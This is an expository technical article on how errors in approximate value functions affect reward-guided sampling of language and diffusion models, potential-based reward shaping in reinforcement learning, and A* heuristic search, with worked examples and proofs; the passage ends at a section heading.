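# How approximate value functions bias what a guided model ends up optimizing

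## Value estimates, guided models and the result they are meant to reach

A value function maps an unfinished output, or any intermediate state of a process, to the reward it is likely to lead to. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has relied on such functions for decades. Developers now also use them to steer generative models. At each step of generation, the sampling program raises the probability of continuations with a high value. The true value function is almost never available, so people use estimates. These may come from a trained neural network, a simplified formula or a rule of thumb, and all of them contain errors. Some errors change what the steered model finally produces, others only delay it, and some have no effect.

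### Two kinds of step-by-step generation

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a decision process in which the state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the prefix.

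A diffusion model makes an image out of random noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds noise to real images until nothing recognizable remains, and a network learns to remove the noise a little at a time. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, typically for 50 to 1,000 steps. Flow models also turn noise into data, but they move along a smooth path defined by a learned velocity field. In both, the partly denoised image is like the prefix of a text, because many different finished images could still come out of it, just as many texts could follow an opening sentence.

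The pretrained model before any steering is the base model, written π_ref.

### The target distribution

A reward r(y) scores a finished output y. It might be the verdict of a network trained on human preferences, the correctness of a mathematical answer, or the predicted stability of a protein. Pure reward maximization would push the model onto a handful of top-scoring outputs, so the usual objective includes a charge for moving away from the base model. The KL divergence measures that movement:

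KL(π‖π_ref) = average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π favours outputs that are rare under the base model. With a temperature β > 0 to set the size of the charge, the objective is

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

One distribution maximizes it, and that is the target distribution:

π_target(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

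where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and put the result into J. What comes out is J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_target). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only at the target.

The same line of algebra gives a yardstick for everything that follows. Any other distribution falls short of the best attainable J by exactly β times its KL divergence from the target, an identity that Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use to turn reward optimization into a sampling problem. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the formula a second reading, with the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. For diffusion models the target has the same form, as Uehara, Zhao and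 colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, set out. (Notation varies a good deal. Some authors write α or η for β, and others, including those of *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), use the inverse, λ = 1/β.)

### The soft value and the exact sampling rule

The formula for the target concerns whole outputs, while a language model has to choose one token at a time. The soft value connects the two. For a prefix consisting of the first h tokens, written y₁…y_h, it is

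V(y₁…y_h) = β·log( average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's completions of y₁…y_h )

V equals the reward on a finished output because there are no continuations left to average over. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) equivalently describes the soft value as the highest expected reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that can still be attained from a given point in the output.

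Two lines show how to use it. Add up the target probabilities of all outputs that begin with a given prefix, then divide by the same sum for the prefix one token shorter:

π_target(y₁…y_h) = π_ref(y₁…y_h)·exp(V(y₁…y_h)/β) / Z

π_target(y_h | y₁…y_{h−1}) = π_ref(y_h | y₁…y_{h−1})·exp(V(y₁…y_h)/β) / exp(V(y₁…y_{h−1})/β)

The last denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the probabilities. At each step, the guided model therefore multiplies each next-token probability by exp(V/β), rescales the results to sum to 1, and samples a token. If V is the true soft value, this reproduces the target distribution exactly for text of any length. Uehara and colleagues state the corresponding theorem for diffusion, with denoising steps in place of tokens.

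Suppose, for example, that a model writes two tokens, each of them *a* or *b* with probability 1/2. Let β = 1, and let the rewards be log 9 for *aa*, 0 for *ab*, and log 4 for both *ba* and *bb*, so that exp(r) is 9, 1, 4 and 4. These values sum to 18, so the target gives *aa* a probability of 9/18, or 1/2. The average of exp(r) is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 after a first *a* and 4 after a first *b*. The stepwise rule therefore draws *a* first with probability 5/9 and then a second *a* with probability 9/10. The product is 1/2, which matches the target.

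The table adds two samplers that use a wrong value at the first token and the true reward at the second. For the first token, one uses the plain average reward and the other uses a constant score of zero.

| Output | Reward | Base model | Target | Guided by average reward | Guided by zero, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 2.20 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.450 |
| *ab* | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
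| *ba* | 1.39 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.286 | 0.250 |
| *bb* | 1.39 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.286 | 0.250 |

The average reward after *a* is 1.10, below the 1.39 after *b*, so the first sampler favors *b* while the target favors *a*. They differ because the plain average lacks the extra weight that the soft value gives to the best completions. Here, guiding the first token with the plain average does even worse than leaving it unguided. The loss is small (about 0.03 on an objective whose maximum is 1.50), but more samples would not reduce it.

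Published methods have made the same substitution. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines the value of a partial text as the expected reward when the base model finishes it, then derives the optimal sampler for a token-by-token objective built on that value. Zhou and colleagues point out that this sampler need not reach the optimum of J, and they give simple decision problems where it provably fails to get the reward or strays too far from the base model.

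### Why people use stand-ins

The soft value is an average over all completions, which are too numerous to enumerate. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 10¹⁶⁵ continuations of 32 tokens. The average can be estimated from a few sampled completions, but a small sample can miss high rewards when they are very rare. In one task from Rohatgi and colleagues, this model has to write a sentence without the letter "e", and only 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts met the conditions. At that rate, 100 completions sampled from the prompt will include no successes about 94 percent of the time. The estimate also has to be repeated for each candidate token at each position. Image models have a similar problem. Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diamond Maps* that sampling each possible finished image requires simulating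 the remaining denoising steps.

The most principled stand-in is regression on sampled completions. A developer lets the base model finish many prefixes, records the rewards, and trains a network to predict exp(r/β) from the prefix. The least-squares optimum is the true average of exp(r/β) over completions, so unlimited data and a flexible enough network would give the soft value. Actual networks fall short because data are finite, training is imperfect, and the network may be unable to represent the true function. For pass-or-fail rewards, the task can become ordinary classification. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), for example, defines the value of an unfinished answer as the probability that the base model will complete it safely.

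Regression has a further weakness, because a network trained only on the base model's texts may be inaccurate on the texts a guided model writes. To address this, Zhou and colleagues let the guided model begin each training text and the base model finish it. A variant of regression replaces the observed reward with the network's own estimate one step later. Zhou and colleagues avoid this variant because they consider it notoriously unstable with deep networks.

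An option that takes less work is to apply a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers, to unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that the standard training does not determine the scores of unfinished answers. It compares only complete answers, so two reward models can agree on every complete answer and still assign arbitrary, different scores to the beginnings. In their extreme case, the reward model gives zero until the last token, as in the right-hand column of the table, so the base model chooses every earlier token without guidance.

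Real reward models come close to this. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested seven of them, built on base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on picking the better of two answers. They were right 84 to 94 percent of the time with complete answers, but only 48 to 60 percent with the first half of each answer, where guessing yields 50. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since half an answer does not settle how the whole turns out. But additional training terms that pull the intermediate scores towards the final one raised half-answer accuracy to as much as 88.9 percent and left accuracy on complete answers about the same, so in the larger models most of the drop came from how they scored partial answers.

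Diffusion models permit another shortcut. The network can guess the finished image from a noisy one in a single step, and the program can score that guess. Holderrieth and colleagues describe the result as highly biased. Hand-made scores are also common. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the text's own probability under the model among them, alongside process reward models, which grade individual reasoning steps. It also cautions that discarding partial answers based on such scores is safe only if the check never rejects a prefix that could still succeed, which learned scores generally do not guarantee.

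Most of these estimates are inconsistent between neighbouring steps. For true soft values, exp(V/β) at a prefix equals the base model's average of exp(V/β) one token later. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) notes that estimates need not satisfy this relation. In the toy case, the average-reward estimate gives exp(1.10) = 3 after *a*, while the average one token later is 5. An estimate that satisfied the relation everywhere would be the exact soft value of some reward, though possibly the wrong one.

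### Four uses of an estimate

Researchers in different fields use the value estimate at different points in the calculation, which affects how much damage an error in it does.

When the real reward arrives only at the end, a developer can add to the learning system's reward at every step the change in the value estimate since the previous step. These additions largely cancel over a complete run, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

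A learner can start from the value estimate and revise it against the rewards it observes. Nikulkov did this with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models that trains a value network alongside the model. He initialized that network with the weights of his reward model, which had already been trained to score partial answers.

A value estimate can substitute for future reward. In bootstrapping, the learner updates towards the estimated value of the next state instead of waiting for the outcome. Heuristic search similarly ranks partial routes by the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining, so the estimate becomes part of the quantity that the program compares.

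When an estimate V̂ is used as a weight in sampling, the program follows the exact rule above with V̂ in place of V. For a language model, this means reweighting the candidate tokens. A diffusion model has infinitely many possible next states, so the program either draws several and keeps the ones with high estimates, or nudges the image in the direction that increases V̂ fastest. The base model's weights don't change, and no later training corrects the estimate.

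### Three possible outcomes

An error in V̂ may not change the result. If V̂ is too high by the same factor for every candidate at a given step, rescaling removes the error. For example, in the letter-avoidance task, Rohatgi and colleagues gave a partial sentence the value 0 if it already contained an "e", and otherwise α raised to the number of tokens still to come, with α from 0.1 to 0.5. The choice of α doesn't affect a sampler that only moves forward, because all candidates at one position have the same number of tokens still to come.

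The same α does matter to a sampler that can also delete tokens and try again, because it controls how often the sampler deletes them. Rohatgi and colleagues designed theirs so that, if it uses the true reward for finished texts, its long-run distribution over those texts matches the target even when the value estimates for partial texts are wrong. The errors then affect only the number of steps the sampler needs.

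In other cases the error changes the end result, as average-reward guidance did in the toy case. Rohatgi and colleagues derive a bound for plain token-by-token sampling that has two parts. Extra computation can shrink the first part but not the second, which depends on the inaccuracy of V̂. "Bias of the end result" here refers to the second part, a difference between final and intended behavior that more compute or more training would not remove.

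Errors in a value estimate that would only slow down a long enough run can bias the result of a shorter one. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the backtracking sampler as soon as it reached a finished text, to save time, and they acknowledge that this can bias its output. Similarly, in training, a poor initial estimate that the learner would eventually have corrected still affects the final model if training ends first. A theorem showing that the result is unchanged in the limit therefore doesn't establish how close a run of ordinary length gets to that result.

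All of this takes the reward as given. A reward can itself be a poor measure of what people want, and a perfect value function would then steer the model to the wrong target. Nikulkov's training shows how easily the two problems can occur together. Nobody observes the true quality of an answer, so the intermediate scores are trained to predict the reward model's final score, including its mistakes. This section is about the error that the value estimate adds to those mistakes, measured by the distance between the guided model's output distribution and the target distribution for the given reward.

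## Theorems under which a value estimate cannot change the final policy

A developer who adds the changes in a value estimate to the reward has a strong guarantee: the estimate can be wildly wrong and the best policies stay the same. The guarantee comes from reinforcement learning, where the standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s'|s, a) of reaching state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

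R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the largest Q-value in s.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In many tasks the reward comes so late that an untrained agent rarely finds it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not punish riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and not punished for the rest.

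Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. Klassen (2016), in slides presenting that paper, gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal after the last. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. If every move right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right and a step back left earn 3 − 2 = 1 in total, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal is worth. If every move left also loses 3, the same two steps earn −2, as they did without any bonus.

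*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the failure on a 20 × 20 grid whose only real reward was in the bottom right corner. One learner received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Its performance got worse over 100 episodes because it found the loop and stopped pursuing the goal.

### The shaping theorem

Let Φ be any bounded function of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward of each step

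F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the process with the added reward has the same optimal policies as the original, whatever the transition probabilities. The short proof adds up the bonuses over T steps:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to T − 1

For every state s_t between the first and the last, the step that enters it contributes +γᵗΦ(s_t) and the step that leaves it contributes −γᵗΦ(s_t), so the two terms cancel. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero. This leaves the original return minus Φ(s₀), and the agent cannot choose its starting state. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force field, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the path. A* search alters the edge costs of a graph in the same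 way.

Starting the sum at an arbitrary state gives a relation between Q-values:

Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays best. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that falls one point short of the optimum before shaping therefore still falls one point short afterward.

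The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. Accuracy affects only how hard the shaped problem is to learn. If Φ equaled V*, the optimal value of the shaped process would be zero in every state. The best action would then have an expected immediate reward of zero, every worse action would have a negative one, and an agent that looked one step ahead would behave optimally. Potentials used in practice are rougher estimates of V*. In one grid world that Ng et al. tested, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so they estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They also tried half of that estimate. They report that potentials built from distances and subgoals can reduce learning time substantially.

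### Bonuses of any other form

Conversely, a bonus that is not a difference of potentials changes the optimal policy in some environment. Suppose a bonus F never changes the set of optimal policies, even in an environment whose real reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal in that environment, so every policy must remain optimal when F is added. All endless runs from a state s must then collect the same discounted total of bonuses. Let −Φ(s) be that total. It equals the first bonus plus γ times the total from the next state, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'), which rearranges to F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

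The argument works only if the agent can choose between runs. Ng, Harada and Russell required invariance under all possible transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues proved the converse for designers who know more about the transitions, for example that an agent on a grid cannot jump diagonally. Their result holds if, wherever two different next states are possible, different actions can lead to them.

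Despite the converse, a bonus that does not come from a potential can still be harmless in a particular environment, because the best action usually leads by some margin. If it leads by 2 points, a bonus of 1 for its rival does not change which action is best. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus with the same expected value for every state and action would also be harmless, though checking this requires knowing the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterize every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method for converting arbitrary bonuses into a form that preserves the optimal policy, even when the total future bonus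 depends on the action.

Rewards written by language models usually lack this structure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its own generated rewards carry no guarantee, and that even a milestone bonus given only once can change which of two runs scores higher. A bonus given at every step is worse in tasks that end, since it can reward delaying the end.

### Shaping is the same as a different starting guess

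Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it changes the entry for (s, a) by a learning rate α times the error

δ = r + γ·max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. Learner L starts from a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F on top of r. Learner L′ never receives F, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If they process the same steps with the same learning rate, their entries change by the same amounts for as long as they learn.

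The proof is by induction. At the start neither table has changed. Suppose the changes so far agree, and write them Δ(s, a). The two errors on the next step are

L: r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ·max[Q₀(s', a') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

L′: r + γ·max[Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + Δ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

In the lower line, Φ(s') is the same for every a', so it can be moved outside the maximum as γΦ(s'). The two expressions are then identical, and so are the updates.

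For example, suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ(s) = 2, Φ(s') = 5, Q₀ = 0 and there is no real reward. Both L and L′ compute an error of 0.9·5 − 2 = 2.5, L from its bonus and L′ from its table. L's entry rises from 0 to 1.25 and L′'s from 2 to 3.25, so they still differ by Φ(s) = 2.

That permanent gap has no effect on behavior if the learner chooses actions by the differences between Q-values in a state. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include greedy, ε-greedy (greedy apart from an occasional random action) and softmax policies. A rule that stopped exploring once some Q-value passed a fixed threshold would treat the two learners differently. The equivalence also requires the Q-values to be stored in a table, so that updating one leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, an update for one action can change the estimates for others, so how much of a starting estimate survives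 has to be tested. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action it actually takes next.

Under these conditions, whether a bad potential can spoil the final policy depends on whether the starting values in the Q-learning table have a lasting effect. Their effect disappears if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate α falls to zero at a suitable pace. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old entry. At a constant rate of 0.1, an entry retains 35 percent of its starting value after ten visits and 0.5 percent after fifty. If the rate falls too fast, some of the starting value remains however long the training. With rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the retained fraction levels off at one half. The standard convergence theorem therefore requires the learning rates for each entry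 to add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum so that random noise averages out. The starting values also take longer to fade than these percentages suggest, because each update's target contains entries for the next state that still carry their own starting values.

The requirement to keep trying every action in every state can make learning slow in practice. Wiewiora warns that in goal-finding tasks, an agent whose value table starts below the true values may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. In deterministic environments, an agent whose table starts too high needs only polynomial time. The choice of potential can therefore determine whether an agent with limited training time ever reaches the goal, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy.

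### What happens where an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanished because the run went on forever. Most training runs stop. For an episode of N steps, Grześ writes the shaped return as

original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

and the agent's actions do influence where it ends up. Take γ = 1, a start potential of 0, and two possible outcomes:

| Outcome | True return | End potential | Shaped return | Shaped return with end potential set to 0 |
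|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The agent now prefers B, and further training will not correct this, because B is the best outcome under the shaped reward. In Grześ's own example, one goal is worth 0 and has potential 1000, while the other is worth 100 and has potential 10. Shaping reverses the choice for any γ above 10/99.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem back by one state, because the sum then ends in the potential of the state before the goal. Any potential shared by all endings also works without discounting, but with discounting, a shared positive potential C adds γᴺC to the return of an N-step episode. This term is larger for shorter episodes, so it rewards finishing early.

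The rule also applies to time limits. If the program cuts off a run at some state, that state's potential must count as zero in that run, though it can keep its usual value in runs that pass through it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds the term left over by an uncorrected 324-step limit at γ³²⁴ times the largest potential, or about 4 percent of that potential when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Planning with a shortened horizon deliberately keeps the leftover term to estimate the reward beyond the cutoff.

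With several agents, the damage can instead be a new Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing strategy alone. Grześ showed this in a two-player coordination game, where a large potential on the worst ending, which is worth −10, creates a new equilibrium there.

Setting end potentials to zero can reward failure during learning. The navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* has a goal and patches of lava, both of which end the episode. One of its potentials is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that the start has potential −1. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best ordinary step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses total 1 whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, so only the task reward distinguishes the two. Until the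 agent learns this, the immediate bonus favors stepping into the lava. Adding 1 to all the other potentials turns that bonus into a penalty of 0.5, but the last step into the goal then carries a penalty of almost 0.9.

### Advice about actions, and advice that changes

*Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that it can advise an agent on what to do. The shaping reward is F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). Its sum telescopes as before, but the shaped Q-value is now the original minus Φ(s, a), which varies between actions. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the advice gives them potentials of 5 and 0. Their shaped Q-values are 5 and 8, so an agent that picks the larger one takes the worse action, because the better action's higher potential was subtracted from its value.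 The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each shaped Q-value before choosing.

A potential can also change during training, as it must if it is itself a learned value estimate. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimal policy survives if each potential is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

When the potential changes during learning, each intermediate term is still added once and subtracted once at the same value, so it cancels. The potential need not converge, and the demonstrations used random potentials that never did. Shaping is no longer equivalent to starting with a different value table, because that table cannot contain later changes to the potential. For a single agent that meets the usual convergence conditions, the changing potential affects exploration but not the final policy.

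The time stamps matter because a program that computes both potentials in a step with the newest version of Φ adds a state's potential under one version and subtracts it under another, and the differences accumulate over the run. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to keep improving its potential throughout training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from predictions of text length, cautions that the standard guarantee does not directly apply once the potential and the policy change together. Both positions are defensible, because the theorem covers changing potentials, but only if the program subtracts the same value for a state that it added. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is unresolved how the speed of such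 changes relates to the learner's stability.

Combining action-dependent advice with advice that changes during learning led to a published error. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to turn any advice R†, such as "+1 for moving right or down", into a potential automatically. Their method trains a second value function, Φ(s, a), on −R† while the agent learns its main task. Once Φ has converged, the shaping reward equals R† on average. They calculated that the Q-values shift by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), and concluded that an agent starting with Φ₀ = 0 could ignore the shift and act greedily.

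*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the flaw. A Q-value at time t counts rewards from t onwards, so the telescoping sum begins at t and the shift is the current potential Φ_t(s, a). Φ₀ is the correct shift only for the first state and action. The converse theorem also gave reason for suspicion, because a method whose bonus converges on average to arbitrary advice ends up training on the real reward plus that advice.

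The test used a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an "expert" who gave a reward of 1 for moves away from it. With a discount factor of 0.3, a loop that collects the advice reward on every second move returns 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10, compared with 1 for stepping into the goal. The original method did not reach the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. Adding Φ_t back before each choice fixed the final policy. But with a good expert, who rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. Good advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training, so the correction subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards added.

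The replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values and picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. This method found the optimal policy despite the bad expert and learned faster with the good one. The guarantee is modest because the advice has no influence once ξ is zero. The fading time was also chosen according to the quality of the advice, with settings of 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one on the small grid. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad would not know which setting to pick.

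### The same sum for a language model

In text generation each token leads from one prefix to exactly one next prefix, and γ = 1. Suppose that a developer trains a model with the usual KL penalty and pays it Φ(new prefix) − Φ(old prefix) for every token, in addition to the reward r(y) for the finished text. For a text y written in response to a prompt x, the total is

r(y) + Φ(y) − Φ(x)

If finished texts have potential zero, this is r(y) − Φ(x). The objective J then drops by the constant Φ(x) for every policy, since the KL penalty does not involve the reward. In the target distribution, the factor exp(−Φ(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every output and the sum Z, so it cancels. Every output, not only the best one, therefore keeps the same target probability at any temperature.

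If finished texts keep a nonzero potential, the target weights become π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) + Φ(y))/β), and the model optimizes r + Φ. In the earlier two-token example, *aa* had a weight of 9 out of a total of 18. A potential of log 2 on *aa* alone doubles its weight to 18 and raises the total to 27, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Real training pipelines only approximate these conditions. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, adds the difference in potential between two points of a run to the reward and cites the theorem in support. But its training algorithm rescales rewards within groups of sampled answers, and the method applies the bonus to whole runs instead of single steps. The paper therefore calls the theorem a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee. A single difference Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) also leaves Φ(s₂) in the total unless a later step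 subtracts it.

The token-by-token calculation shows why the guarantee does not carry over to guidance. In the shaped problem, the soft value of a prefix is V − Φ, the original soft value minus the potential. The exact rule weights each candidate token by the exponential, divided through by β, of its immediate bonus plus the soft value that follows:

[Φ(new) − Φ(old)] + [V(new) − Φ(new)] = V(new) − Φ(old)

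Φ(old) is the same for all candidates, so the true soft value determines the choice among them. A guided sampler with V̂ = Φ uses only the left-hand bracket and so treats the right-hand bracket, which is the error of the estimate, as zero. Unlike guidance, training with shaped rewards lets a model learn that error and cancel it.

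## Theorems from heuristic search on when a wrong estimate changes the path found

Heuristic search looks for the lowest-cost path through a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges that each have a cost. The heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost from node n to the goal. It is a value estimate with the sign reversed, because a low remaining cost corresponds to a high value. The program adds h to known costs much as shaping adds a potential to rewards, but it also uses h to decide where to look next and when to stop.

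### A* and the errors it tolerates

The standard algorithm is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It keeps a list of open nodes, meaning nodes that it has reached but not yet expanded, and ranks them by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path to n found so far. In each round A* takes the open node with the lowest f, closes it and computes f for its successors. If it later finds a cheaper way to a closed node, it reopens that node. It stops when the node it takes is a goal, where h is zero.

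Let h*(n) be the true remaining cost from node n, and C* the cost of the cheapest complete path. A heuristic h is admissible if h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every node. The straight-line distance between two towns is an admissible estimate of the distance by road, since no road is shorter.

With an admissible heuristic, A* returns a cheapest path. To see why, choose any cheapest path and follow it from the start to the last node that A* has closed with the correct g. When A* expanded that node, it gave the next node on the path a correct g as well, so the next node must still be open. (Before the first round, the start itself is the open node.) Call this open node n. Then

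f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = C*

If A* has reached a goal by a suboptimal path, that goal has an f above C*, so A* expands n before it would accept that path.

The proof uses h only at nodes on one shortest path, so A* still finds a shortest path if h overestimates at other nodes. Underestimates anywhere only slow the search. With h = 0 everywhere, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which expands nodes in order of their distance from the start.

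Small changes to the inequality give guarantees for imperfect heuristics. If h overestimates by at most ε, then f(n) ≤ C* + ε, so the returned path costs at most ε more than the cheapest one. This bound does not grow with the number of steps, because f adds a single estimate to the exact cost of the path so far. If the program multiplies an admissible h by a weight w ≥ 1, then f(n) ≤ g(n) + w·h*(n) ≤ w·C*, so the returned path costs at most w times the minimum. This is Pohl's weighted A* (1970), which Hernández describes as a well-known way to save substantial running time by giving up optimality.

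Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had already suggested such a trade. For roads, they proposed estimating the remaining distance as the sum of the east–west and north–south distances to the goal, instead of the straight-line distance. The sum can exceed the true road distance, but they expected the search would usually still find the shortest route, often with fewer expansions.

### Why an unchanged optimum can still be missed

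Suppose a graph has a start S, a goal G and two routes between them. The route through A costs 1 + 1 = 2, and the route through B costs 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The heuristic h gives the correct remaining cost at S and B, with h(S) = 2 and h(B) = 1.5, but overestimates it at A, where h(A) = 3 and the true remaining cost is 1.

A* expands S and computes f(A) = 1 + 3 = 4 and f(B) = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. It expands B and reaches G at a cost of 3. Since G now has the lowest f, A* stops and returns the higher-cost route. The loss of 1 is within the bound of 2. If h(A) had been below 2, A* would have expanded A before accepting the route through B, so it would still have found the optimal route with an overestimate of 0.9.

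The same computation has a second description. Give each edge from u to v the altered cost

c′(u, v) = c(u, v) + h(v) − h(u)

and run Dijkstra's algorithm. Along a path from S to n, the heuristic terms telescope as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving g(n) + h(n) − h(S), or f(n) − h(S). Dijkstra's algorithm on the altered graph therefore expands nodes in the same order as A* on the original. Every complete path has its original cost minus h(S), so the ranking of complete paths is the same for every h, however bad.

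| Edge | Original cost | Altered cost |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 2 |
| A to G | 1 | −2 |
| *Total through A* | *2* | *0* |
| S to B | 1.5 | 1 |
| B to G | 1.5 | 0 |
| *Total through B* | *3* | *1* |

The route through A still has the lower total, by 1, but the algorithm returns the other route because of its stopping rule. Dijkstra's algorithm stops when the goal has the lowest total on the list. This rule is reliable only if extending a path can never lower its total, which isn't true when an edge has a negative weight. Here the algorithm stops with G at 1 and A at 2, before following the next edge from A, which would subtract 2.

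On a finite graph, a search that continued until no open nodes were left would find the cheapest path with any heuristic. It could not keep lowering costs forever by going around a loop, because the heuristic terms cancel around the loop and leave its original, positive cost. The error in h therefore biases the result only because the search stops early, which is the purpose of using a heuristic.

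The cheapest path from n to the goal has altered cost h*(n) − h(n), so a heuristic is admissible if no path from any node to the goal has a negative total altered cost. Consistency is the stricter condition that no single edge has a negative altered cost, or h(u) ≤ c(u, v) + h(v). Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* with a consistent heuristic never has to reopen a node. They also proved that, apart from ties, no other algorithm with the same information and guarantee expands fewer nodes.

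### Pruning removes the guarantee

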